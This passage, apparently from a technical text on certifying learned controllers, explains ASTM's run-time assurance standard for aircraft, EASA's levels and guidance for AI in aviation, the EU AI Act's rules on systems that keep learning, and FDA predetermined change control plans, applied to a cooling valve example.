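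### The run-time assurance standard for aircraft

Like the Simplex architecture, *run-time assurance* pairs an unproven function with a monitor and a trusted backup. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as active, describes such a system for unmanned aircraft. The unproven function can be a neural network, commercial software or a person. In the standard's example of a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the unproven function is the pilot.

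The standard defines the *coverage* of the system as

(D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …).

Each D_RF is the set of operating points where evidence from the design stage supports a given fallback, and each D_M is the corresponding set for a monitor. The designer must ensure that the system operates only where at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. For example, a valve-only fallback does not cover a halved cooling capacity at 40 kW, even if the monitor recognises the fault.

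Other requirements match the tests above. The designer must account for every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery, prevent harmful jumps during switching, and ensure that the system detects and handles failures of its own components. ASTM recommends, but does not require, preventing frequent switching and setting an acceptable false alarm rate. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function. The failure calculation supports this advice, since a poor policy that causes more departures relies more often on the same detector and fallback.

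The 2021 version allows engineers to upgrade the unproven function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This makes sense if the safety argument rests on the monitor and fallback. But a new policy can change the departure rate and the states in which the fallback takes over, so engineers have to check that both remain within the assumptions behind the approval.

### European aviation rules and learning in operation

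The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. In its 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA defines Level 1 as assistance to people and Level 2 as cooperation, which can include automatic actions under human oversight. Level 3 covers automated operations with little or no real-time human intervention. A flight controller that acts several times a second without supervision would be closest to Level 3.

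Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper gives guidance for machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It covers models that developers freeze before approval, not models that continue to learn in operation. Developers can train a policy offline with reinforcement learning and then freeze it, so using reinforcement learning does not imply learning in operation. EASA added reinforcement learning and Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, which it opened for ten weeks of consultation in June 2026.

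Binding rules are less advanced. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, which covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A later proposal will adapt the general rules to separate areas of aviation.

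### Approving changes in advance

The EU AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs through feedback loops. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

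An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU laws. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Operators who plan to retrain an older controller should therefore check whether retraining would count as a significant design change.

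The Act applies only in part to civil aviation, where aviation law is to incorporate the AI requirements. According to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026), the amendment also makes an exception for machinery. Whether the Act applies directly to a valve controller therefore depends on the equipment and its use as well as the learning method.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar approach for medical devices, called a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new marketing submission for each one. The plan does not permit arbitrary learning, and every update has to pass the tests specified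 in the plan.

For the valve table, such a plan could allow each of the four entries to vary within the interval calculated for retraining, and require engineers to repeat the tests before each release. Permitted changes to a neural network are much harder to describe in advance, because one update can affect actions throughout the trained region.
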